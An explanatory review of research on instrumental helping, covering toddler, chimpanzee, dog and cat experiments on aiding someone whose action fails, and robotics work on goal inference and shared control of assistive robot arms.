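# How toddlers and robots help people who fail at a task

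## What it takes to finish someone else's failed action

Instrumental helping means helping someone reach a practical goal they are failing to reach. Developmental psychologists study it in small children by staging mishaps and watching how the children respond. Roboticists want machines to help people who cannot grip, reach or steer well enough to finish a task alone.

In a mishap that recurs in this research, a man drawing with a marker drops it on the floor and reaches for it but cannot get to it. A toddler who has just met him is in the room. The man does not ask for help and will not praise or reward it. If the toddler picks up the marker and hands it to him, that is instrumental helping, and the man is its recipient. Warneken and Tomasello (2006) included this scene among the ten in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, and many later studies borrow from that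 set.

The man's problem is practical, which distinguishes helping him from other kinds of kindness. Dunfield (2014), in *A construct divided*, sorts early prosocial behaviour (behaviour meant to benefit someone else) by the problem it addresses. Helping addresses an instrumental need, which arises when someone cannot complete what they set out to do. Sharing addresses the lack of some resource, and comforting addresses distress. A response that suits one problem may do nothing for another. Dunfield gives the example of a crying person whose stomach is rumbling. If hunger caused the tears, food will stop them, but a person too upset to eat needs comfort first.

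The borders between these kinds are not sharp. If someone presses a button on a toy and no music plays, a child could hand over a toy that works, point out the right button, lend a favourite toy or console the person. Bridgers and Gweon (2018), in *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping*, use a case like this to argue that helpers choose a form of help based on what went wrong and what they can do.

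Imitation is easy to confuse with helping because both can start from the same failed attempt. In one procedure that Dunfield describes, an adult tries and fails to pull a toy dumbbell apart, then gives it to the child. A child who pulls it apart has worked out what the adult was trying to do, but the adult may be no better off. In the marker scene, a child might imitate the man by stretching an arm towards the floor, or adopt his goal by fetching the marker and starting to draw. A child who is helping wants the man to achieve his goal. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* treats helping in this sense as a second-order goal, meaning a goal about how well another agent fares.

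Toddlers may simply tend to fetch whatever has just hit the floor. To rule this out, psychologists pair each mishap with a control condition, a matched scene with the same objects and similar movements but no problem to solve. In an example from Warneken and Tomasello's review *Varieties of altruism in children and chimpanzees* (2009), the adult drops a pen by accident in one version and throws it down on purpose in the other. A child who fetches the pen equally often in both is responding to the falling pen. In older studies, researchers had watched children join in with tidying up or mending a toy, but without such a comparison they could not separate help from play.

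### The steps of helping

Warneken and Tomasello name two requirements for an act of this kind: the helper must understand the other's goal and must want to help with it. Dunfield makes working out the cause of the problem a requirement of its own. Add what a robot needs in order to be of any use, and the job comes to six steps:

1. See that an action has failed, or is about to fail.
2. Infer the goal. Goal inference is working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do.
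3. Be moved to do something about it.
4. Decide whether to act, and when.
5. Choose an act that will get the person to the goal.
6. Notice if the guess about the goal was wrong, and stop or change course.

Most of this looks trivial in the marker scene, because the man's arm points at the object and the helper only has to do what he was trying to do. Other scenes from the same experiment are harder for the helper. In one, a man carrying a stack of magazines bumps into the closed doors of a cabinet. He is trying to put the magazines away, but the useful act is to open the doors. In another, a spoon drops through a hole in a box, and the man gropes for it through the hole, which is too small for his hand. He does not know about a flap in the side of the box. A child who also gropes through the hole will probably do no better than he did.

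Means-inference is Bridgers and Gweon's term for finding the cause of the trouble and something that would fix it. They argue that this is often the central problem in helping. People who need help usually know what they want, and can often say so, but are stuck because they don't know how to get it.

A machine can make the same mistake. Baraglia, Nagai and Asada (2014), in *Prediction Error Minimization for Emergence of Altruistic Behavior*, wrote a program that predicts a person's next move and makes that move itself if it is overdue and the prediction is certain enough. This works when a ball is out of the person's reach. If the predicted move is putting a book into a closed cabinet, the program will fail as the person did until something opens the door.

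To decide whether to act, a helper has to judge, among other things, whether the act is within its power, worth the effort and permitted. A toddler may be unsure, for example, whether picking up a stranger's hat is allowed. These judgments depend on the act, so the helper needs some act in mind before it can decide, and the order of the steps is loose. A child who does nothing may therefore still be willing to help, as Bridgers and Gweon stress. The child may not know what to do, or may doubt being able to do it.

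Sometimes doing nothing is correct. *MindHelper* (2026), a robotics paper on helping people in the home, gives its robot the explicit option of staying silent. The robot looks for a person's false beliefs, for example about where an object is, but it should step in only when the mistake blocks the person's task. Somebody who wrongly thinks the scissors are in the drawer needs no help until they want the scissors. The robot should then do something minimal, such as fetching them.

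### Why a failed action is hard to read

When an action succeeds, its result shows the goal. If a man opens a cabinet and puts magazines in it, he presumably wanted them there. *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, a study of how infants understand unsuccessful reaches, examines failures because the goal goes unfulfilled and so does not show in the person's movements.

What an observer sees can have several explanations. *Unwilling or unable*, a study of how dogs respond to human intentions, points out that a failed attempt, an accident, an impossible task and a deliberate failure can all end in the same outward result. For example, a marker ends up on the floor whether a man drops it or throws it there.

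The cabinet example is harder to interpret. Bridgers and Gweon observe that a man who bangs into its doors most plausibly wants them open, but he might be trying to get round the cabinet, or banging for fun. In the control condition, he is trying to lift the magazines onto it. Depending on his goal, a helper should open the doors, get out of his way, leave him alone, or perhaps take some of the weight, but the bump alone isn't enough to identify that goal.

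The evidence around a failure narrows down the possible goals. An arm stretched towards a visible object nearly identifies the goal, which is why Warneken and Tomasello (2007), in *Helping and Cooperation at 14 Months of Age*, think reaching is easier to read than other kinds of failure. In their cabinet scene, the clue comes from what the man does before he fails. He opens the doors, puts one pile of parcels inside and shuts the doors. His hands are full only on his second trip, when he bumps into the doors. A child who remembers the first trip has good reason to think the second pile belongs in the cabinet too.

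Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, trace failures to mistakes in the goal, the plan or the action. Someone spelling "fiery" with lettered blocks may have the wrong goal, "firey". Or they may plan badly and bury a block they will need later, or plan well and drop one. The same behaviour often fits more than one of these explanations, and small details make one more likely than another. Someone who turns back for their keys one step from the house has probably made a slip, while someone who turns back at the bus stop probably never thought about the keys.

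A helper should not assume that people act efficiently, although doing so makes their goals look easier to infer and many goal-inference programs have assumed something close to it. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) note in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that methods which assume every goal is achievable cannot infer what someone wanted once that person has made it permanently unachievable. If a man locks himself out, an observer who assumes that his actions serve his goals will wrongly conclude that he wanted to be outside without his keys.

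### The same scene with a robot arm

Someone in a wheelchair might use a joystick to steer a robot arm mounted on the chair, but be unable to get the gripper to a cup on the table. More than 13% of American adults with physical disabilities struggle with at least one everyday task, such as eating or dressing, according to *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021), and arms like this could let some of them manage without a caregiver.

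The difficulty comes largely from the controls. A robot arm can move and turn in many directions, but a joystick controls only a few at a time. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes a feeding arm with a two-axis joystick and three control modes. To bring a fork to one bite of food, the user has to switch modes repeatedly to change which movements the joystick controls.

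In shared control, also called shared autonomy, a person and a robot steer the same device at once. The user pushes the stick, and the robot adds movement towards what it infers the user wants. Two of the six steps hardly arise, because the user, who is the recipient here, is already known to need help, and the designer has decided that the arm will give it. The robot must still infer the goal, which is hard because, if the cup stands beside a bowl, the first half of a reach for either looks much the same. Javdani and colleagues note that a system may be unable to predict the goal confidently until the user has nearly achieved it, when most of the struggle is over.

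Having the user state their goal would sometimes be enough, but goals often vary continuously, as with the exact spot where a glass should go or the size of a bite. Javdani and colleagues also cite earlier findings that making people spell out their goals leads to poor collaboration.

A helper that cannot yet tell which goal is right can give each candidate a probability and revise the probabilities as evidence comes in. As an example with made-up figures, suppose a table holds a cup, a bowl and a phone, and nothing yet favors any of them, so each starts at one third. The user pushes the stick left. For each object, the program estimates how likely that push would be if the user wanted that object: 0.6 for the cup, 0.3 for the bowl and 0.1 for the phone. It multiplies each old probability by the matching estimate and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The next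 push veers away from the bowl, and the estimates are now 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The products are 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04, which rescale to 0.75 for the cup, 0.15 for the bowl and 0.10 for the phone.

The procedure is Bayes' rule. A push that suits all three objects equally well leaves their probabilities unchanged, and a few pushes towards the phone would make it a plausible target again. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule to track what a joystick user wants.

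However, the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the user does, so if the user is reaching for a light switch behind the table and the program considers only the cup, the bowl and the phone, one of those three can come out well ahead. To catch the error, the program has to check, before rescaling the figures, whether the user's pushes would be unlikely under every goal on its list. Fu and colleagues include a check of this kind, and the robot hands back full control when the user's inputs match none of the proposed goals. Their system also proposes new goals as the scene changes, so opening an oven may add "put food in the oven" to the list.

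Psychologists use similar mathematics to model how people understand one another, though this doesn't necessarily mean that people do calculations in their heads. Gordon (2020), in *Building machines that better understand human goals*, gives the example of wanting to help a friend who is cooking. Once the friend makes dough, you can rule out every dish that isn't baked. You then watch for sliced apples or pecans, and offer to help when you are sure enough which pie it is.

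### How the two lines of research met

Shared control grew out of teleoperation, the steering of machines from a distance, for which Javdani and colleagues cite work as early as 1963. The toddler experiments entered computer science largely through research on goal inference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues open their paper with 18-month-olds who offer help after watching an adult's plan fail, and ask how a machine could do the same. Gordon's article about that work, written for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, begins with the toddler and the cabinet. It quotes one of the researchers, Vikash Mansinghka, who says the larger aim is "to reverse-engineer 18-month-old human common sense."

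That work treats the toddler's ability as a target to match. The program infers what somebody wants, but other machinery would have to open the cabinet. Baraglia and colleagues also drew on an explanation of why infants help. They proposed that infants do so to reduce prediction error, the gap between what they expected to happen next and what happened. They built a program based on this proposal and tested it on unfinished actions, using a method inspired by Warneken and Tomasello's. In *Prediction Error Minimization for the Emergence of Prosocial Helping Behavior*, Baraglia (2016) aims both to understand how helping emerges in infants and to reproduce it in robots. The second aim is easier to check, because a working program can show that a mechanism is enough to produce helping, but toddlers may do it some other way.

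Psychologists, in turn, have borrowed from computational modeling. Bridgers and Gweon look to computational models to describe the child's decision formally, separating the goal, the possible means and how demanding each one is. Researchers can then ask which of these parts was missing when a child did not help.

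## What toddlers do when an adult fails

The marker and cabinet examples come from a 2006 experiment in which Warneken and Tomasello tested 24 children aged 18 months, an age when children speak few words or none. A man the children had just met ran into ten different problems, and the researchers counted how often the children did what would solve them.

The tasks covered four kinds of trouble: an object out of reach (the marker), a physical obstacle (the cabinet), the wrong means (groping for the spoon in the box) and the wrong result (a book sliding off the stack the man was building). Each task had its own control version. Every child did all ten tasks, five with the problem and five as controls, and the researchers varied which five. This let them compare, for each task, 12 children who saw the problem with 12 who saw the control.

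When there was a problem, the trial ran for up to 30 seconds in three phases. For the first ten seconds the man looked only at the object. For the next ten he looked back and forth between the object and the child. In the last ten he also named the problem ("My marker!"). The phases let the researchers measure how much prompting a child needed.

Of the 24 children, 22 helped in at least one task. They took 5.2 seconds on average to help, and 84% of their helping acts came in the first ten seconds, before the man had looked at them. In six of the ten tasks, children did the useful thing significantly more often when the man had a problem than in the control. The table lists those six tasks, along with the results for the 14-month-olds whom Warneken and Tomasello tested on the same tasks in a study published in 2007.

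| Task | The adult's problem | Control scene | More help than in the control at 18 months? | At 14 months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | Drops a marker while drawing and cannot reach it | Throws the marker down and does not reach | Yes | Yes |
| Clothespin | Drops a clothespin while hanging up towels and cannot reach it | Throws the clothespin down and does not reach | Yes | Yes |
| Paper ball | Collects paper balls with tongs but cannot reach those on the child's side | Picks up the balls beside him and puts them back | Yes | Yes |
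| Cabinet | Bumps into the closed doors with full hands while trying to put things inside | Bumps into the doors while lifting things on top | Yes | No |
| Books | Tries to put a book on a stack, but it lands beside it | Places the book beside the stack | Yes | No |
| Flap | Drops a spoon through a hole that is too small for his hand | Throws the spoon in on purpose | Yes | No |

The other four tasks, which Warneken and Tomasello label Clips, Cap, Chair and Tool, showed no significant difference. That is weak evidence that toddlers can't or won't help in them, because with 12 children in each group only a large difference reaches significance. If no child does the useful thing in the control version of a single-trial task, at least five of the 12 who see the problem must do it for Fisher's exact test, which the researchers used for such tasks, to give a p-value below the usual 5% threshold.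 With four children, the p-value is about 9%. A study this size would therefore usually find no significant difference for a task that led a quarter of toddlers to help.

The six positive results are more reliable, because if children ignored the man's needs entirely, ten tests at a 5% threshold would produce an average of only 0.5 false positives. But three of the six involve reaching, and the evidence for each of the other kinds of trouble comes from one task and 24 children.

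To be counted among the 22 out of 24 who helped, a child had to help only once in five tasks, some of which allowed several tries. The count also isn't adjusted for children who would have done the same thing in the control. It is good evidence that nearly all toddlers of this age can help, but a poor guide to how likely a given toddler is to pick up a given marker.

### What the controls rule out

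A child might hand the man his marker for reasons other than wanting to help, but none of the following would make the child more likely to return a dropped marker than a thrown one. A child who likes markers would pick it up in both conditions, because the marker is equally attractive in each. So would a child who wants things off the floor or back where they were, because a thrown marker makes as much mess as a dropped one. A child who found the fall funny and wants to see it again should be at least as likely to return a thrown marker. The man also looks at the marker in both conditions, so a child who goes for whatever an adult is looking at would go for it in both.

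The man bumps into the cabinet doors in both the test and the control, so noise and surprise can't explain a difference in how often children help. At 18 months, children opened the doors more often when he was trying to put his load inside.

However, the two versions of a scene differ in more than whether the man needs help. He strains to reach his marker when he wants it back, but not when he has thrown it away. Toddlers often see adults hold out a hand for something, so a child might take the reach as a request and comply without understanding that the man has a problem.

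Warneken and Tomasello argue against this reading in their 2007 paper. People who request something usually look at the other person or speak, and most of the help came while the man was doing neither. In three quarters of helping acts, the children gave him the object straight away instead of holding it while his arm was out, which suggests that they had decided to hand it over before they fetched it. His hand was also shaped to grasp something, whereas people who ask for an object usually hold the palm up, and in the paper-ball task he was reaching with tongs.

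These points are reasonable, but a toddler might still treat any straining arm as a request, so scenes without one make a better test. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) describes an experiment that Warneken published in 2013, in which children of 25 and 28 months fixed problems for an adult who did not know she needed help, for example because she was facing away. They did so more often than in control scenes where nothing needed fixing. However, these children were at least seven months older than those in the 2006 experiment.

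*Prosocial behavior in toddlerhood and early childhood* (Paz, Davidov and colleagues, 2023) followed a much larger group of 151 Israeli children and tested them at home at 18 and 36 months. At 18 months, an experimenter pretended to drop her pen by accident towards the child. For 15 seconds she looked at it and said "my pen" a few times in a neutral voice, and then she reached for it for another 15 seconds. She never made eye contact. Among the children who helped, 84% did so before she reached.

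Some of the experimenters got the procedure wrong and reached for the pen straight away. Their mistake provides a rough test of what the arm adds, which seems to be very little. Of the 61 children who saw an immediate reach, 53% helped, compared with 52% of the 86 who saw the two stages in order. The children were not assigned to these groups at random, but there is no obvious reason why the mistake would have favoured one kind of child.

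Eighteen-month-olds will help a man who reaches in silence or a woman who mentions her pen without reaching. It is less certain whether they would help as readily if the adult neither reached for the object nor mentioned it. Paz and colleagues also had no control condition, so some of the toddlers who helped may just have enjoyed handing over a pen.

Even a perfect control of this type would not show why toddlers help. A toddler might respond to a man in difficulty because the child likes joining in with adults, whether or not the child cares about his marker. Dahl and Paulus note in *From Interest to Obligation* that one-year-olds in helping experiments often play instead of helping, even when the task is simple.

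### Fourteen months

For the 2007 study, Warneken and Tomasello recruited 24 children who had just turned 14 months and gave them the six tasks that had worked at 18 months. Each child saw three tasks with the problem and three in the control version, so each task again compared 12 children with 12 others. They also made the control more similar to the problem version. In 2006 the man had looked at the object for 20 seconds in control trials, compared with up to 30 seconds when there was a problem. In 2007 both versions lasted 30 seconds, and in both he began to glance at the child after the first 10 seconds.

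The younger children helped only in the three reaching tasks. They took 6.9 seconds on average to help, nearly as quick as the older children, and 71% of their helping acts came before the man looked at them. Eighteen of the 24 helped at least once, but on average a child helped in only 28% of the trials in which the man had a problem, or 39% counting only the reaching tasks.

The clothespin result is the marginal one of the three positive results. The researchers expected more help when there was a problem, so they used one-tailed tests, which detect a difference in only one direction and make it easier to reach significance in that direction. On an ordinary two-tailed test, the marker and paper-ball results would still have been significant, but the clothespin result would not.

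The 14-month-olds were physically able to open the cabinet and the box, but failed to do so for the man. Before he came into the room, a second experimenter had let each child open the cabinet doors and the flap in the side of the box to get toys, so the children had made the movements he needed minutes or seconds earlier. Some still copied his mistake, reaching through the hole and fumbling for the spoon. Warneken and Tomasello offer two explanations, which their design could not separate: wanting to put something away may be harder to recognise than wanting to get something back, or the children may have understood what he wanted without knowing how to bring it about.

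The same children showed a similar limit in a test of cooperation. A toy sat inside a movable cylinder set into a box, and one person had to push the cylinder up from below and hold it there while a partner on the other side took the toy out. The children took the toy when the adult pushed, but most did not push the cylinder up when he stood at the opening and reached towards the toy. Those who did push it up tended to let it drop just as he was about to take the toy. As with the cabinet, the useful act looked nothing like the one the adult was attempting. In the researchers' earlier test with the same apparatus, 18-month-olds did much better.

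Helping probably broadens between 14 and 18 months, but the helping data alone are weak evidence for this. A significant result at one age and a non-significant result at another do not show that the ages differ, especially with 12 children in each group. The numbers of children who helped at least once are not comparable either, because the older children had five problem tasks in which to help and the younger ones had three.

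### How common helping is

Larger samples show lower rates of helping than 22 out of 24. When Paz and colleagues dropped the pen, 52.5% of the 18-month-olds brought it back. In a second task on the same visit, the experimenter packed away her toys and searched for a ball that the child could plainly see, asking aloud where it was. The researchers also counted pointing at the ball or searching hard for it as helping, and again 52.5% helped. Across both tasks, 72% helped at least once. With about 147 children, the margin of error on the pen figure is roughly eight percentage points either way.

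Half is still a high rate compared with other kinds of kindness at that age. When the experimenter pretended to hurt her knee and cried, 10% of the toddlers tried to comfort her or get help. When the child's own mother pretended to hurt a finger, 37% did. When the experimenter's snack bowl turned out to be empty, 37% shared a snack with her, nearly all of them only after she held out her bowl or asked.

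By 36 months, comforting and sharing had become much more common, but instrumental helping had barely changed, with 76% of the children helping in at least one of two tasks. This does not show that helping had stopped developing, because the children now had different tasks, gathering up spilled crayons or finding keys under a sheet of paper. Helping at 18 months also did little to predict helping at 36 months. The correlation was 0.15, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. A toddler who ignores a dropped pen may be shy, busy or puzzled that day, so the test is weak evidence of what the child is like in general.

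Most of the early experiments used children from Europe or North America, but researchers have since tried similar tasks elsewhere. *Early Social Cognition in Three Cultural Contexts* reports that one-year-olds in rural Canada, Peru and India performed mostly alike on tests of helping and other basic social skills. In *Helping Infants to Help*, Vreden, Köster and colleagues (2026) gave out-of-reach tasks to infants in rural Uganda, a Ugandan city and the north of England, testing 273 at 16 months and 221 of them again at 22 months. The Ugandan infants helped a stranger unprompted more often than the British ones. This kind of helping is therefore not peculiar to Western families, though its rate varies, perhaps partly because parents encourage it differently.

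### Chimpanzees

In 2006, Warneken and Tomasello tested whether the children's behaviour was specifically human by giving similar tasks to three young chimpanzees raised by people from birth. The person who needed help was a caretaker the chimpanzees saw every day. In the reaching tasks, she dropped objects such as a lid or the sponge she was using to clean a table. Each chimpanzee had 13 chances to fetch her an object when she was reaching and 13 in the control. Alex fetched 5 objects when she was reaching and none in the control, Alexandra fetched 10 and 3, and Annet fetched 9 and none.

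Each of those differences is statistically significant for the individual animal, which shows that some chimpanzees can do this. The results don't show how many would, because there were only three subjects and they had an unusual upbringing. Caretakers had rewarded them for handing over objects they were already holding, though not for fetching things that were out of a person's reach.

The chimpanzees did not reliably help with obstacles, wrong results or wrong means. Warneken and Tomasello then tried two more tasks of these types, with a more obvious problem and more time, and still got no help. They concluded that children and chimpanzees are both willing to help but differ in how well they can interpret a need. Like the chimpanzees, the 14-month-olds helped only with reaching.

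The next experiment removed the familiar caretaker and used far more animals. Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, tested 36 wild-born chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 36 18-month-old children in Germany. For the chimpanzees, an experimenter lost a tug-of-war over a stick, which ended up where only the chimpanzee could get it. For the children, someone snatched the pen the experimenter was writing with. The experimenter then either reached for the lost object or only looked at it.

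Both species handed the object over more often when the experimenter reached for it, and offering a reward made no difference to either. Of those who saw the experimenter reach, 12 of 18 chimpanzees and 16 of 18 children helped at least once in ten trials. The children depended less on prompting, giving 77% of their help in the first half-minute, before the experimenter called their name or looked at them, compared with 47% for the chimpanzees. When the stick lay in the same spot with nobody around, the chimpanzees often picked it up but hardly ever put it outside the bars, so they were not just in the habit of passing sticks out.

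In a follow-up, the researchers brought back subjects who had helped at least once and made helping harder. Chimpanzees had to climb 2.5 metres, and children had to clamber over obstacles. Both species kept helping, but they now helped just as much when the experimenter was not reaching for the object. They probably remembered from the first experiment that the experimenter wanted it. The scene without reaching was then no longer a good control, because the subjects had another reason to think help was needed.

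In the last of the three experiments, chimpanzees could help each other. One was trying to reach food behind a door that a chain held shut, and another, in a separate room, could release the chain. In the control, the food was behind a different door, so releasing the chain would not help. Seven of nine chimpanzees released it more often when it would help. In early trials, the chimpanzees released the chain 67% of the time when it would help and 56% of the time in the control. The gap widened in late trials, to 89% and 39%.

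That may not be help, because a partner pushing at a door also draws attention to the door and its chain. A later, stricter test used chimpanzees from a group that had done well in earlier helping tests. For six of them, releasing a peg unlocked a partner's food box, and for seven others it locked the box. Both sets released the peg about equally often, and less often as the trials went on, as one would expect if they were interested in the peg rather than the partner's food.

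In *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, a review of research on children and other primates, Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2024) would not count such a case as prosocial, because they require that the helper intend the benefit. They also list attraction to an object among the things that experimenters may need to control for. This worry could also apply to the toddler experiments, since their controls compare an act that helps with one that makes no difference, never with one that does harm. Still, attraction to whatever an adult is struggling with would explain only why a child picks up the marker, not why the child then gives it away.

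### Dogs and cats

Pets are a useful comparison because they live in the same homes as toddlers and often see people lose things. For *Dogs’ behaviour is more similar to that of children* (2026), Melitta Csepregi and colleagues in Hungary tested 19 children aged 16 to 24 months, 38 untrained dogs and 22 cats. A parent or owner handled a dishwashing sponge and then turned away, and an experimenter hid it while the child or animal watched. The parent or owner then searched for it, repeating "I can't find it. What should I do?" without addressing anyone.

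Each of the three trials was easier than the last. The sponge was at first covered and out of the subject's reach, then visible but still out of reach, and finally within reach. *Cats, unlike dogs and toddlers, help you only when it helps them* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) reports that by the last trial, more than half the dogs and nearly half the toddlers indicated where the sponge was, and some brought it over. The cats watched as attentively as the others but never approached the sponge and rarely indicated where it was. *Dogs are more like toddlers than cats* (Eötvös Loránd University, 2026) reports that over 75% of the dogs and children indicated or retrieved the object, but does not tie this figure to the final trial.

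With only 19 toddlers, both numbers are imprecise. "Nearly half" is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to about 70%. The contrast with the cats is large enough to hold despite this imprecision. The claim that dogs and toddlers behave alike is less certain, because a sample this small could easily miss a sizeable difference between them.

Csepregi and colleagues recorded showing (looking back and forth between the object and the person) and fetching separately from walking up to the sponge or pawing at it. A dog that does the latter may just be interested in something a person has recently handled. They also ran a trial in which the hidden object was the subject's own favourite food or toy. The cats behaved like the dogs and children in that trial, so they could evidently keep track of a hidden object and point it out to a person with their eyes.

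The extra trial changed what the cat stood to gain, so it doesn't show that cats understand the situation and feel no need to step in, as one outside scientist whom Mukhopadhyay quotes concludes. A cat can want its treat without knowing that its owner wants a sponge. The check with the marker thrown on the floor is different because it changes whether the person needs anything.

The dogs' motives are also disputed. In *Reward expectation drives dogs choices in a prosocial test* (2026), dogs could operate an apparatus that delivered rewards to themselves, to a human partner, to both or to nobody. They used it more when they got a reward themselves, and a partner's presence made only a marginal difference. The researchers concluded that the dogs were acting in their own interest, but warned that small changes in procedure may greatly affect what dogs do in these tests. Pulling an apparatus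 to deliver a reward is also very different from showing an owner where the sponge went, and a dog might do one and not the other.

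## How toddlers work out what the person wants

A toddler who hands a man his marker may have worked out that he wants it back. Or the child may only be reacting to the man's outstretched arm or upset look, without considering what he wants.

Warneken (2015), in *Precocious Prosociality*, argues that toddlers understand the goal of the person they help, largely on the grounds that they help in unfamiliar situations, often without being asked. Paulus (2019), in *Is young children’s helping affected by helpees’ need?*, argues that infants help in response to signals, and that other people's needs only gradually come to guide their help.

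Researchers cannot tell the two readings apart from the marker scene, because the man's arm points at the thing he wants. To do so, they have to remove the signal, aim it at the wrong object, or have two people give it at once.

### Using what the person did earlier

In *Goal attributions and instrumental helping at 14 and 24 months of age*, Hobbs and Spelke (2015) had a woman ask toddlers for help without indicating which of two toys she wanted. She sat behind a table with a ball and a teddy bear in front of her. Three times she looked at both toys and reached for the same one. The toys then swapped sides and moved to the child's edge of the table, where a raised platform hid them from the woman. As a tray rolled them within the child's reach, she held out an open palm and asked for help. The child had to go by which toy she had reached for earlier.

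Each child had four chances to give her a toy. The 18 children aged 14 months gave her one 72% of the time, so they evidently understood that she wanted something. But they gave her the toy she had chosen 1.28 times on average and the other toy 1.61 times, which is no better than guessing. The 18 children aged 24 months gave the right toy 2.78 times on average and the wrong one 1.56 times. These figures add up to more than four, presumably because some children handed over both toys. She thanked the children whichever toy they gave, so they could not have learned the right answer from her reaction.

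Hobbs and Spelke tested the difference between the two ages directly and found it significant. But the two-year-olds' preference for the right toy was modest. On the first trial in which they gave anything, ten gave the right toy, seven gave the wrong one and one gave both.

Results from another group of 14-month-olds suggest that the age difference may be smaller. These children watched the woman reach for the same toy between six and twelve times, in case three had been too few to remember. They gave her the right toy on an average of 1.83 trials and the wrong one on 1.28, which was still not a significant difference. Of all the toys they handed over, 59% were the right one, compared with 64% for the two-year-olds and 44% for the first group of 14-month-olds. The significant age difference comes from comparing the two-year-olds with that first group. Fourteen-month-olds may therefore be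 able to work out which toy the person wants, but less well than two-year-olds.

They do seem to notice what the woman wants. In another experiment, 14-month-olds only watched. After seeing her reach repeatedly for one toy, they looked longer when she reached for the other toy than when she reached for the same toy in a new place. Infants usually look longer at what they did not expect, so these children probably expected her to reach for the same toy again. When they had to choose what to give her, that knowledge made little or no difference.

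Hobbs and Spelke then restored the signal by letting the woman see both toys and having her stretch towards one while saying that she couldn't reach it. Over the four trials, the 14-month-olds clearly favoured the toy she was reaching for. This makes it unlikely that the earlier groups had failed because they wanted to see her play with something new. Half the children had previously seen her choose that toy and half the other one, but this had no detectable effect. Hobbs and Spelke take that as further evidence that 14-month-olds go only by what a person is doing now. It is weak evidence, because an adult would also hand over whatever the woman was currently reaching for.

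Warneken (2013), in *Young children proactively remedy unnoticed accidents*, also removed the request. While a child was busy with something else, an adult's can fell off a table without the adult noticing. In the more tightly controlled of two experiments, the adult did not notice in either the experimental or the control condition. The conditions differed only in whether the adult had picked up a can that fell earlier or left it on the floor.

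*Evidence for proactive and reactive helping in two- to five-year-olds* (Aime, Broesch and colleagues, 2017) reports that a third of children returned a can at least once at 22 months, half at 25 months and three quarters at 28 months. By 25 months, children returned cans only if the adult had shown a wish to have them back. Aime and colleagues repeated the test with 19 children aged two to five in villages on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu. These children also helped more when the adult's wishes were clear. The sample is too small to show much about how common such help is on Tanna, but the result suggests that it isn't peculiar to North America.

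No reach, groan or glance prompted these children, so the simple idea that children respond to such signals cannot explain what they did. They might still have been following a rule about cans. A child who has just seen an adult put a fallen can back on the table may conclude that cans belong there, and return the next one without any idea of what the adult wants.

Both sets of experiments suggest that something changes at around two years, but children warn others earlier than that. In *One-year-olds warn others about negative action outcomes* (Knudsen and Liszkowski, 2013), an unpleasant object lay hidden in an adult's way. Children of 12 and 18 months pointed it out to her unprompted, and pointed less if the object was pleasant or if she had watched someone put it there. Nothing had gone wrong yet, so the children had no failed action to respond to. They had to keep track of what she had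 seen and expect that she would not like what she was about to find. However, they did not have to choose between two things she might want, and pointing is easier than fetching.

### When the person is mistaken

Sometimes a person looks for what they want in the wrong place. In an experiment from *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm* (Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2009), a man puts a toy caterpillar in one of two boxes and goes out to get his keys. While he is away, a second experimenter moves the caterpillar to the other box as a trick and locks both boxes. The man comes back, tugs at the lid of the first box without managing to open it, and sits down looking puzzled. The child has already learned how to unlock the boxes. Unlocking the first would only show the man that it is empty, so to help him, the child should get the caterpillar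 from the other box.

In the control condition, the man stays in the room and watches the caterpillar move. He then tugs at the same empty box. He knows the caterpillar isn't there, so he presumably wants the box open for some other reason, and the child should open it.

| Age | Man did not see the move: children who went to the caterpillar's box | Man saw the move: children who went to the box he tugged |
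|---|---|---|
| 2½ years | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| 18 months | 18 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| 16 months | 20 of 25 | 14 of 25 |

At all three ages, the children's choices differed significantly between the two conditions. The man tugged at the same box in the same way in both, so a child who responded only to the tug would have opened that box every time. The evidence is weakest for the 16-month-olds, who split almost evenly between the boxes when the man had seen the move, perhaps because many of them just wanted the caterpillar.

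Buttelmann and colleagues concluded that 18-month-olds understand false beliefs, a striking claim because children usually cannot say where a mistaken person will look for something until they are about four. Besides the 50 infants in the table, they tested 28 other 18-month-olds but left them out because they did not help on their own. Eighteen of these did not help at all, and ten helped only with a parent's assistance. Including those ten barely changed the result, but the infants who never helped could not affect it.

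Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues (2018), in *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind*, point out that the two conditions differ in more than what the man believes. Only the mistaken man is tricked, which draws attention to the caterpillar. He also stopped playing with it to get his keys, so he will probably want to carry on. The man in the control condition lets someone else move the caterpillar without objecting, as if he had lost interest or it were not his. A child could use these differences to guess which man wants the caterpillar.

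They call this kind of reasoning teleology, by which they mean seeing what would make a situation better and acting on the facts, without considering anyone else's point of view. When rain starts falling on a birthday cake, the cake needs shelter whatever people believe about the weather. Similarly, a child may know where the man's caterpillar is and see that he would be happier with it.

To test this, Priewasser and colleagues added a third box, which had never held the caterpillar. The man again missed the move, but when he came back he tugged at the third box. If children reason from his beliefs, they should help him open it, because he has no reason to think the caterpillar is there. If they reason that he was playing with the caterpillar and will want it back, they should lead him to it. The results, from 54 children aged between about 18 and 32 months, favoured the second account, teleology.

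These results do not show that the children ignored what the man believed. A man who comes back and pulls at a box he has never used may have forgotten where he put his toy, and a child who thought he had forgotten would also lead him to the toy. Priewasser and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier experiment by Allen (2015), in which the man tugged at the box that held the toy, although he should have thought it was empty. Children directed him to the toy as often as when he tugged at the empty box. Allen argued that if the children were reasoning from his belief, they should have sent him to the empty box. Priewasser and colleagues reply that a person could have many reasons for opening a box they believe is empty.

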